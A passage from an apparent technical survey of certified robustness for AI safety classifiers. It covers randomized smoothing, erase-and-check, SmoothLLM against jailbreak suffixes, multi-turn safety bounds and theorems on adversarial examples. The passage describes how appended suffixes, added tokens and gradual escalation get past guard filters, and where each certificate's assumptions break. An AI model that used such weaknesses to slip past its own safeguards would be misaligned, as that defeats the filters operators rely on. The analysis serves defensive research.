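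Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn an activation vector back into a prompt, so they cannot say which text, if any, corresponds to a failing point. They did find failures among the 10,000 harmful examples themselves, where the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, all well below the thresholds. They take this as confirmation that the failures are not just an effect of the boxes' shape.

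The single boxes, however, were certain to fail before anyone applied the formula, because a box drawn around all 10,000 examples contains the ones that the guard labels safe. Running the guard on the examples would have revealed the same faults and also shown which texts caused them. The formula would be more informative for a box in which the guard labels every known example correctly. A failure there would be new, but it could also be in an empty corner like the one at (1, 3).

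### What a passing box would prove

If a box passed, the guard would label every text whose activations fall inside it as unsafe, including texts that nobody has written yet. No amount of testing could guarantee this. The guarantee's value depends on which texts fall inside the box. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the harmful examples that Kezins and colleagues had held back. The GPT-2 box contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless examples, and a pass would have guaranteed that the guard labelled those unsafe too.

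A pass also would not show that the verdict stays the same after a small change to the prompt. The box limits the activations, and a typo or a new word might move them out of it. To rule this out, we would need a bound on how far an edit can move the activations. If the head's verdict is stable within a distance r of some activation vector, and the transformer before it has a Lipschitz constant K, then the guard's verdict is stable within r/K of the original embedding. The result for the head is exact and takes very little compute, but extending it to a guarantee about inputs requires a usable value of K, which nobody has for ordinary transformers.

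## Guarantees from random perturbation and token deletion

An operator can build a second classifier with provably stable verdicts around a guard model, even if nobody can compute a useful Lipschitz constant for the guard. The second classifier runs the guard on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the verdicts. Inputs that are close together produce much the same copies, so the combined verdict changes slowly between them, however erratic the guard is. The method works for any network because the proof uses only the guard's verdicts.

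### Voting under noise

In randomized smoothing, the alteration is random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f that takes vectors, such as images or embeddings, and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the verdict that f is most likely to give on x + e, with e ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise e adds an independent random number to each coordinate of x, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely verdict and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g gives the same verdict at every point closer to x than

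R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the two vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

With only two verdicts, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x unsafe. If x moves by δ, the whole cloud of copies moves by δ too.
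2. Many different classifiers agree with that 90%. The one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies 1.28σ from x.
3. For this worst case, the unsafe share after the move is Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 1.28σ, which is 0.64.

After a move of 0.3, for example, at least 75% of the copies are still classified as unsafe. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because f might be the linear classifier in step 2.

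The result is a margin certificate like those for Lipschitz networks. Cohen and colleagues note a later proof that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Here the constant is 2 and the margin is 1.28, and dividing the margin by the constant gives 0.64 again. The certificate applies only to g, so an operator who deploys f without the voting gets no guarantee.

### The price in samples and accuracy

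Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely verdict, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower limit on its probability. They take one minus this limit as p_B. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a radius. The chance that it returns a wrong radius is at most α, which they set to 0.001, so the expected number of wrong radii over 10,000 inputs is at most ten.

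Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Using fewer copies saves time but limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same verdict. After n unanimous votes, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n), which gives these radii for σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

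A thousand times as many copies make the radius only about 2.5 times as large.

Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than R, which can't alter g's classification but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure usually abstains.

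On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. The 37% at a radius of 1 is well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached with a Lipschitz network, but Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling error and need no vote. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% for the network used at a radius of 0.5 to 44% for the one used at a radius of 3.

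Each of these certificates covers a single input. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error rate on new inputs from the same source, even when someone alters each input within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which also control Lipschitz certificates.

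### Smoothing in high dimension

The formula for R does not contain the number of dimensions d, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, which is about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Images with this much noise look nothing like ordinary training images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images.

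The certificate also weakens if an attacker may change every coordinate a little. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion, in which a Euclidean radius of r guarantees only r/√d when the limit applies to each of the d coordinates separately. For the photograph, 0.64 shrinks to about 0.0016 per colour value, less than half of one brightness step.

Cohen and colleagues reply that a larger version of the same picture can take more noise before it becomes unrecognisable, so σ can rise with resolution. This is because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. An embedding has no obvious equivalent of higher resolution, so there is less reason to expect that σ can rise in the same way for text.

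### Deleting tokens until the original returns

Adding noise to an embedding has the further problem that hardly any of the noisy points correspond to text. A certificate about real prompts is easier to get by altering the tokens themselves, and for one kind of change it needs no voting at all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call their procedure erase-and-check. It takes a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe, and a number d:

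1. Run the filter on the prompt.
2. Delete up to d tokens in every permitted way, and run the filter on each shortened prompt.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these texts, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and someone adds at most d tokens to P to evade the filter. One of the deletions removes exactly the added tokens and restores P. The filter flags P, so the procedure labels the altered prompt harmful. This holds whatever the added tokens are and however they were found.

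The cost depends on where the added tokens may be. If they can only be at the end, the procedure deletes from the end, one token at a time. If they can form one block anywhere, it has to try every block, and if they can be scattered through the prompt, it has to try every combination. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to run this many times:

| Position of the added tokens | d = 3 | d = 20 |
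|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The first two rows are practical for a small filter. The last is practical only for very small d.

The share of harmful prompts with a certificate equals the share that the filter flags when they are unaltered. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, this was 92% for a filter made by prompting Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. These rates are the same for every d and every position. However, DistilBERT's training data included requests from AdvBench, so it may flag a smaller share of requests written in another style.

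If the filter is random, as the Llama 2 filter was, the guarantee is again probabilistic. The procedure is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original.

### False alarms from deletion

Erase-and-check labels a prompt safe only if the filter passes every shortened version, so each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, deleting the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a", which a filter could easily flag. To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the procedure labelled 98% of safe prompts correctly with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

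Erase-and-check cannot avoid some false alarms if added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For example, "Write a poster telling drivers to pass the school at 200 km/h" is harmful, but inserting "not" before "to pass" makes it harmless. Deleting "not" restores the harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt, erase-and-check must block the harmless one too. A better filter would not prevent this error, because the guarantee depends on the same deletion that causes it.

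The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, which are still classified as harmful after someone adds to them. A safe prompt may be classified as harmful after an addition. Kumar and colleagues consider this acceptable because users have little reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. That is true of users, but someone who can add text to another person's prompt, for instance through a retrieved document, might want to get it blocked.

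Erase-and-check gives much stronger certificates than randomized smoothing, according to Kumar and colleagues. It needs only one altered copy of the prompt to be flagged, whereas randomized smoothing takes a vote and needs most of them, and a long addition will leave some unwanted tokens in nearly every copy. They also tested a faster version that runs the filter on a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it detected over 90% of the attacked prompts. This version has no certificate, because it may skip the deletion that removes the whole addition.

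### Replaced words

Deleting tokens can restore a prompt that had tokens added, but not one that had words replaced, because the original words would still be missing. A certificate for replaced words therefore has to come from voting over many altered versions of the text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps s of a text's n words at random and replaces the others with similar words. It makes 1,000 versions this way, discards those whose meaning has drifted, and has a language model classify the rest.

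Suppose two texts differ in d words. If the random choice keeps none of those words, both texts should produce the same version and get the same verdict. The chance of keeping at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The vote shares of the two texts can therefore differ by at most Δ. With three words kept out of ten, Δ is 0.30 for one replaced word and 0.53 for two. If 95% of the versions of a prompt are unsafe, replacing one word leaves at least 65%, so the verdict stands. Replacing two words might leave only 42%.

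Wang and colleagues get larger radii by multiplying Δ by a factor γ, the largest possible chance that the verdict changes when a differing word is kept. They can't measure γ, so they use the winning verdict's vote share, assuming that keeping a differing word is roughly independent of the verdict. This can certify a text that the strict bound would not. With a vote share of 0.8 and Δ = 0.30, the strict bound guarantees a vote share of only 0.5, which is not a majority. Setting γ to 0.8 raises that figure to 0.56, so the text is certified against a one-word change.

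A second gap is that the two versions are sure to be identical only if the filled-in words depend only on the words that were kept. Wang and colleagues take their replacements mainly from a dictionary of synonyms, and looking up a synonym seems to require the removed word. If the original has "thoughtful" where the altered text has "polite", the filled-in words may differ.

With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of short texts, 3.51 words for the topic of news items and 1.16 words for mathematical problems. None of these tasks is safety classification, so the results don't show how a guard model would perform. The method is designed for synonym substitutions, but the radius counts any replaced word, even one that changes the meaning, as from "behind the railing" to "beyond the railing".

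### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Voting can also protect the main chat model, using verdicts on its replies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed such a defence in *SmoothLLM* against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give a reply it was trained to refuse. They mainly targeted jailbreaks in which a program finds a string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, and appends it to a harmful request. They found that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters usually made it fail.

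SmoothLLM makes copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken reply if more than half are jailbreaks, and otherwise returns one that isn't. With more than six copies and random character replacement, the attack success rate fell below 1%, from 98% on the open model Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. With two copies, it fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

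Every extra copy requires another run of the chat model, and the altered text makes ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defence was weaker against jailbreaks that another language model writes in ordinary prose, roughly halving their success on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues add a theorem, which requires an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α now be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. Under the assumption, α is the chance that at least k of the random changes hit the suffix and replace a character with a different one. The probability that the whole defence succeeds is then

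Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

This is the chance that at least half of the copies resist. It differs from the certificates above because its condition concerns a string the attacker chooses. An operator can check the other conditions by counting votes or running a filter, but can't check whether a suffix that nobody has written yet is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification.

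### A certificate fitted to data

The assumption is false even for the attacks that inspired it. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) changed increasing numbers of characters in adversarial suffixes and found that the success rate declined gradually, without dropping to zero at any number k of changed characters. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak works with probability at most ε when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

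In their worked case, an operator wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and sets ε to 0.05. For Llama 2, the success rate after k changes roughly follows the fitted curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which drops to 0.05 at k = 5.49, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 10% of them:

1. It changes 24 characters per copy, and on average ten of these are in the suffix.
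2. The chance that at least six are in the suffix is 0.978.
3. The jailbreak then fails with probability at least 0.95, so α is at least 0.978 × 0.95 = 0.929.
4. With ten copies, at least five resist with probability 0.99998.

Two copies would already give 0.995. These figures are far above the 95% target, but they depend on the inputs being accurate. If the suffix had 30 characters instead of 100, the chance in step 2 would fall from 0.978 to 0.06, and the bound would be useless. An operator doesn't know in advance how long a suffix will be.

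The value of ε is also an average over 500 harmful prompts, while the definition applies to each suffix separately. The difference matters because voting removes only independent failures. Suppose 5% of suffixes survived any change and the other 95% never survived six changes. The average would still be 0.05, but every copy of a prompt with a surviving suffix would produce a jailbreak. The defence would then succeed about 95% of the time, with ten copies or a thousand.

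The curve describes suffixes that a program optimised against an undefended model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't see the random changes and doesn't adapt to them. Suffixes chosen to survive random changes could follow a different curve, and the prose jailbreaks in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tests already needed a higher k. Robey and colleagues tested suffixes optimised against a stand-in for SmoothLLM and found them no more effective than ordinary ones. This is useful evidence about one attack, but a certificate should hold without tests of individual attacks. Cohen and colleagues' radius holds for every change up to that length, regardless of what the attacker knows.

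### Conversations of several turns

All of these guarantees concern a single prompt, but a conversation gives an attacker many attempts. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study the probability that all k turns stay safe when the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. If p is the worst-case probability that a turn stays safe, the simplest lower bound is pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. Keeping it above 0.9 would require ending the conversation after two turns.

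Without further assumptions, no better bound is possible, because if the turns are independent and each is safe with probability p, the probability that all k are safe is exactly pᵏ. Liu and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of structure in conversations that would justify a higher bound.

One condition is persistence, which a system has if, with probability at least β, each turn stays safe and also keeps a fixed share of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. All k turns are then safe with probability at least βᵏ. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, but β can't be greater than p, because every persistent turn is by definition safe. Safe turns are therefore at least as likely as persistent ones, even in the worst case. For Llama 2 they report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, but β can only come out higher because of how they estimated the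 two numbers.

The other kind of structure is more promising. They sort the states of a conversation into clusters, called modes, and bound the risk from a turn that stays in a mode separately from the risk from a turn that moves to another. In their example, a turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98 and a turn that changes modes is safe with probability 0.7. For twenty turns, including three moves, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.24, compared with 0.12 from the simple bound with p = 0.9. The gain depends on moves being rare. An attacker who could force a move at every turn would reduce the bound to 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.001.

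Liu and colleagues combined both ideas and applied them to six models, allowing up to five character edits per message. They reported lower bounds on safety of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For Vicuna, the bounds were 0.28 and 0.08. In tests where conversations gradually escalated towards a harmful request, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials. Observed safety was above the bound for every model, but a low bound is easy to exceed, and such tests can't confirm a claim about the worst case.

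There are two reasons not to treat these figures as certificates. First, the definitions require the worst case over all permitted edits, but Liu and colleagues estimated the safety of each mode from 100 random samples, which measure an average. Second, some of the reported figures contradict the combined formula. It multiplies the mode bound by β at least once for every move, so the result can never exceed the mode bound alone, but for Llama 2 over five turns they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone.

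Sampling would limit the result even if everything else were sound. If all 100 sampled turns were safe, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of a safe turn would be 0.97. For ten turns, the lower limit on the probability that all are safe would be only 0.74.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that the word "guarantee" may lead people to trust a system too much. One of their reasons is that manipulated inputs can also carry valid certificates. Suppose a smoothed guard labels a prompt safe with a radius of 0.64. If an attacker moved the prompt by less than that, the guard would have labelled the original safe too, so the attack did not change the label. If the attacker moved it further, the certificate gives no information about the original. The operator therefore needs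 to know how far an attacker can move a prompt.

Attackers who alter images often want their changes to be invisible, which gives a rough limit on how large a perturbation a guarantee needs to cover. Prompts have no such limit because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards doesn't need to hide the changes, and the added text can be longer than the request. Erase-and-check with d = 20 covers up to 20 added tokens because the operator chose that number, but an attacker can add more.

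Another reason is that each certificate covers one kind of change. Erase-and-check does not cover replaced words, word-level voting does not cover added ones, and none of the methods here covers free paraphrase. Some of these methods could be combined. If the filter inside erase-and-check were a voting classifier with a valid certificate for replaced words, deleting the added tokens would leave a prompt that the certificate still covers. But with 1,811 shortened prompts and 1,000 versions of each, one verdict would take about 1.8 million runs of the underlying model.

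Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip searching within the radius because no change there will succeed. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a concern for smoothing, which produces a separate radius for every input, but an operator can keep those radii private. Erase-and-check reveals little beyond the value of d.

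Misplaced trust is most worrying for the SmoothLLM and multi-turn figures. A reader cannot tell from a certified success probability of 0.99998 that it assumes a suffix of 100 characters, a fitted curve and an attacker who doesn't adapt.

In response to the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none, Cullen and colleagues accept that it improves security but fear that it will make operators neglect other defences. For erase-and-check, a partial guarantee does seem better than none, because it follows from a short proof and holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The risk comes mostly from how people report it. "The filter catches 92% of these requests, and adding up to 20 tokens at the end cannot change that" is accurate, while "92% certified safe" could lead to the misunderstanding that Cullen and colleagues describe.

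## Whether accurate classifiers can be adversarially robust at all

Certified radii for images are small, and certificates for prompts cover only a few kinds of change. This may be because current methods are weak, or because no accurate classifier can do much better. In 2018 several researchers supported the second explanation with theorems about high-dimensional geometry. The theorems are correct, but they assume that the data are spread widely over the space of possible inputs. Later work described kinds of data for which a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

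### Why most points are close to any large set

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with data on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where distance runs along the surface. On an ordinary globe (n = 3), the southern hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. In n dimensions, a half sphere and all points within ε of it cover at least

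1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.627 × 0.0068, or about 99.6%, even though 0.1 is small compared with the distance of 3.14 between opposite points on the sphere. The squares of a point's 1,000 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.03 from zero. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so very few points are more than 0.1 above it.

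The bound holds for any set that covers at least half of the sphere. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem which implies that if we expand such a set to include every point within ε of it, the result is smallest when the original set is a half sphere.

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to a classifier under three conditions:

- The classifier gives every point on the sphere a verdict and never abstains.
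- It gives the verdict c to at most half of the sphere.
- The inputs that truly belong to class c are nowhere more than V times as dense as inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

With probability at least 1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2), the classifier either misclassifies a random input from class c or assigns a different label to some point within ε of it.

Here is the proof for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The other verdicts cover at least half of the sphere, so at least 99.58% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of them. At most 0.42% of the sphere is farther away, and that region contains at most V × 0.42% of class c's inputs. If class c is spread evenly over a half sphere, V is 2, so at least 99.1% of its inputs are either misclassified or vulnerable.

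A similar theorem covers images whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. If the images were spread evenly over all possible values, a change of Euclidean length 1 would be enough to change the classification of 99.97% of the images in any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. By comparison, the two most distant images with 3,072 colour values are 55 apart. The guarantee is much weaker when the limit on the change applies to each colour value separately.

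### From rare errors to errors near most inputs

Under this definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere, almost every point is within 0.1 of the true boundary, where the correct label changes. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this by counting only altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, but even a small error rate can mean that most inputs are close to one the classifier gets wrong.

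Their theorem uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of the data. Concentration of measure means that α(b) is tiny even at distances that are short compared with the whole space. For data spread evenly over the 1,000-dimensional sphere, α(0.1) is at most 0.0042. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these data, the argument runs as follows:

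1. Suppose at least half of the points were more than 0.1 from every error.
2. At least 99.58% of the sphere would then lie within 0.1 of those points.
3. The errors cover 1% of the sphere, so some error would have to be among that 99.58%. It would be within 0.1 of a point that is supposed to be further than 0.1 from every error, which is a contradiction.
4. So more than half of the points lie within 0.1 of an error. These points form a set covering more than half of the sphere, so at least 99.58% of all points lie within 0.1 of that set and within 0.2 of an error.

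Greater accuracy improves robustness only slightly. With an error rate of 1%, more than half of the points are within about 0.09 of an error, and with an error rate of one in a million, that distance rises only to about 0.16. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports this pattern in trained models, which classified most random points correctly even though those points were close to an error.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works. By contrast, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth. That result covers untrained networks, so it doesn't settle how robust a trained safety classifier can be.

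### Whether real data are spread out

The sphere bound depends heavily on V. In the example, it guarantees nothing once V exceeds about 236. In 1,000 dimensions, a class reaches that density when it is spread evenly over a cap that extends about 85° from its centre, which is only about 5° short of a half sphere. Real images are far more tightly packed, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

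Shafahi and colleagues show that high dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable. Enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones quadruples the dimension, but it also doubles the Euclidean length of both the image and the change needed to fool every classifier. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. Small changes caused misclassification much more easily in the photographs, even with robust training, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least partly to the photographs' greater variety. They call their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the size of the change and how it is measured.

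Images may even lie on a thin surface within the space of pixel values, which would make V infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that an attacker can first add a little random noise, which thickens the surface, and then make another small change. The bound applies to the thickened data, but it is informative only if the noise spreads the images widely enough.

Another argument starts from a generative model, which turns random numbers into images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) describes a result by Fawzi and colleagues that limits how robust classifiers can be if the generative model is smooth and its random numbers follow a normal distribution. The result does not cover images on a low-dimensional, non-smooth surface, because it requires examples from different classes to come from nearby random numbers.

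Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate concentration from samples of real images. Their estimates implied a limit on robustness far above what the best trained classifiers achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) argues that these estimates might be inaccurate because the search for the worst set was heuristic, and proposes a better method. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the estimates from that method strengthened the original conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability.

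### Classes with a gap between them

If there is a wide enough gap between the classes, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this and measure the gap in four image collections. They define the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

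| Images | Usual perturbation budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

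Suppose every safe input is at least 2r from every unsafe one. Let S be the set of safe inputs and U the set of unsafe inputs, and give each point x the score

f(x) = (dist(x, S) − dist(x, U)) / 2r,

where dist is the distance to the nearest member of a set. A positive score means unsafe. An unsafe input is at distance 0 from U and at least 2r from S, so its score is at least 1. Moving a point by d changes each distance by at most d, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. With a margin of at least 1, the verdict is stable for every change shorter than r, and the same holds for safe inputs. For CIFAR-10, the smallest gap of 0.212 gives r = 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

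This is consistent with the theorems about spheres, because two classes with such a gap cannot both be large. If each class covered more than 0.42% of the 1,000-dimensional sphere, more than half of the sphere would lie within 0.1 of one class and more than half within 0.1 of the other. Some point would then be within 0.1 of both, so the classes would be at most 0.2 apart.

The classifier in the proof requires every possible input of each class, whereas Yang and colleagues measured finite collections. They acknowledge that some photographs of dogs may look like cats, and that curated collections mostly leave such images out. Networks also do much worse than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on test images, but 0% under attack. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the output near each training image, gave 84.5%, or 48.6% under attack. Accuracy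 under attack was about 91% on the training images, so most of the errors on attacked test images came from a failure to generalise. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise.

### Data packed into a small volume

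Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can be robust only if at least one class has most of its inputs in a very small volume. They call such data concentrated, but this is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which makes most inputs close to any large set. Inputs packed into a small volume can stay away from the decision boundary.

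A verdict is stable under perturbations of size ε only if the input lies at least ε inside the region that receives that verdict. In high dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region leaves almost none of its volume. For example, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier's robust error is at most δ, some class has at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region with that verdict.

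A small volume is not sufficient, because two classes could share it, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Each class must have a set containing at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share ω of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + ω. This condition allows a little overlap between classes, unlike the theorem by Yang and colleagues.

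Their example puts a small class within 0.1 of a point P on the sphere, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and spreads a large class evenly over the rest of the sphere. The small class has infinite density at P, so the sphere bound guarantees nothing. In 1,000 dimensions, a classifier with its boundary at distance 0.5 from P can withstand any change of less than 0.4 to almost every input, because fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of the large class lie within 0.9 of P. But the general theorem gives no procedure for finding such a classifier.

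### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has two kinds of features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

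Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with y, but the sign of their average matches y 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can reduce this accuracy to 0.13% by moving the average across zero. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate, and changes smaller than 1 do not affect it.

For any classifier with error rate e, Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy under attack is at most

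p · e / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. The attack makes the weak features of an input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 look exactly like those of an input with y = −1. The attacked input is then indistinguishable from an unaltered input with y = −1 whose first feature is misleading. Such inputs make up 5% of each class, so a classifier with 1% errors can label at most a fifth of them +1. It therefore gets at most a fifth of these attacked inputs right, which gives the 19% bound (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19).

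The conflict disappears if x₁ is always right (p = 1), because a classifier can then ignore the weak features. The theorem also requires a budget of at least 2η. If the attacker can change each feature by only η/2, the average still gives the right answer 93% of the time. Yang and colleagues add that the toy classes overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded, and that with a gap between the classes a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The budget in the example is also large enough to change which label is more probable, even for someone who knows exactly how the data are generated, like a budget that lets an attacker turn one digit into another.

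Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training lowered accuracy on unperturbed real images when they used all the training data. When they used only a few training images, robust training could improve that accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

### Learning a robust classifier from examples

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it from examples. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the theory of how many examples a learner needs to come close, with high probability, to the best classifier in a given class. For ordinary accuracy, the learner can choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. The number of examples it needs grows with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

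*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors can fail, even for linear classifiers whose boundaries lie within a fixed distance of the origin. In the paper's example, some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, but any learner that must return a member of the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The permitted perturbations in this example are artificial. A learner that may return a classifier from outside the class can succeed, but the best known methods may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

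Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, make the task slightly easier. Let R_r(h) be the robust error of a classifier h, which is the share of inputs that h gets wrong either as they are or after some change of at most r. A tolerant learner must, with high probability, return a classifier ĥ with

R_r(ĥ) ≤ min R_{(1+γ)r}(h) + e,

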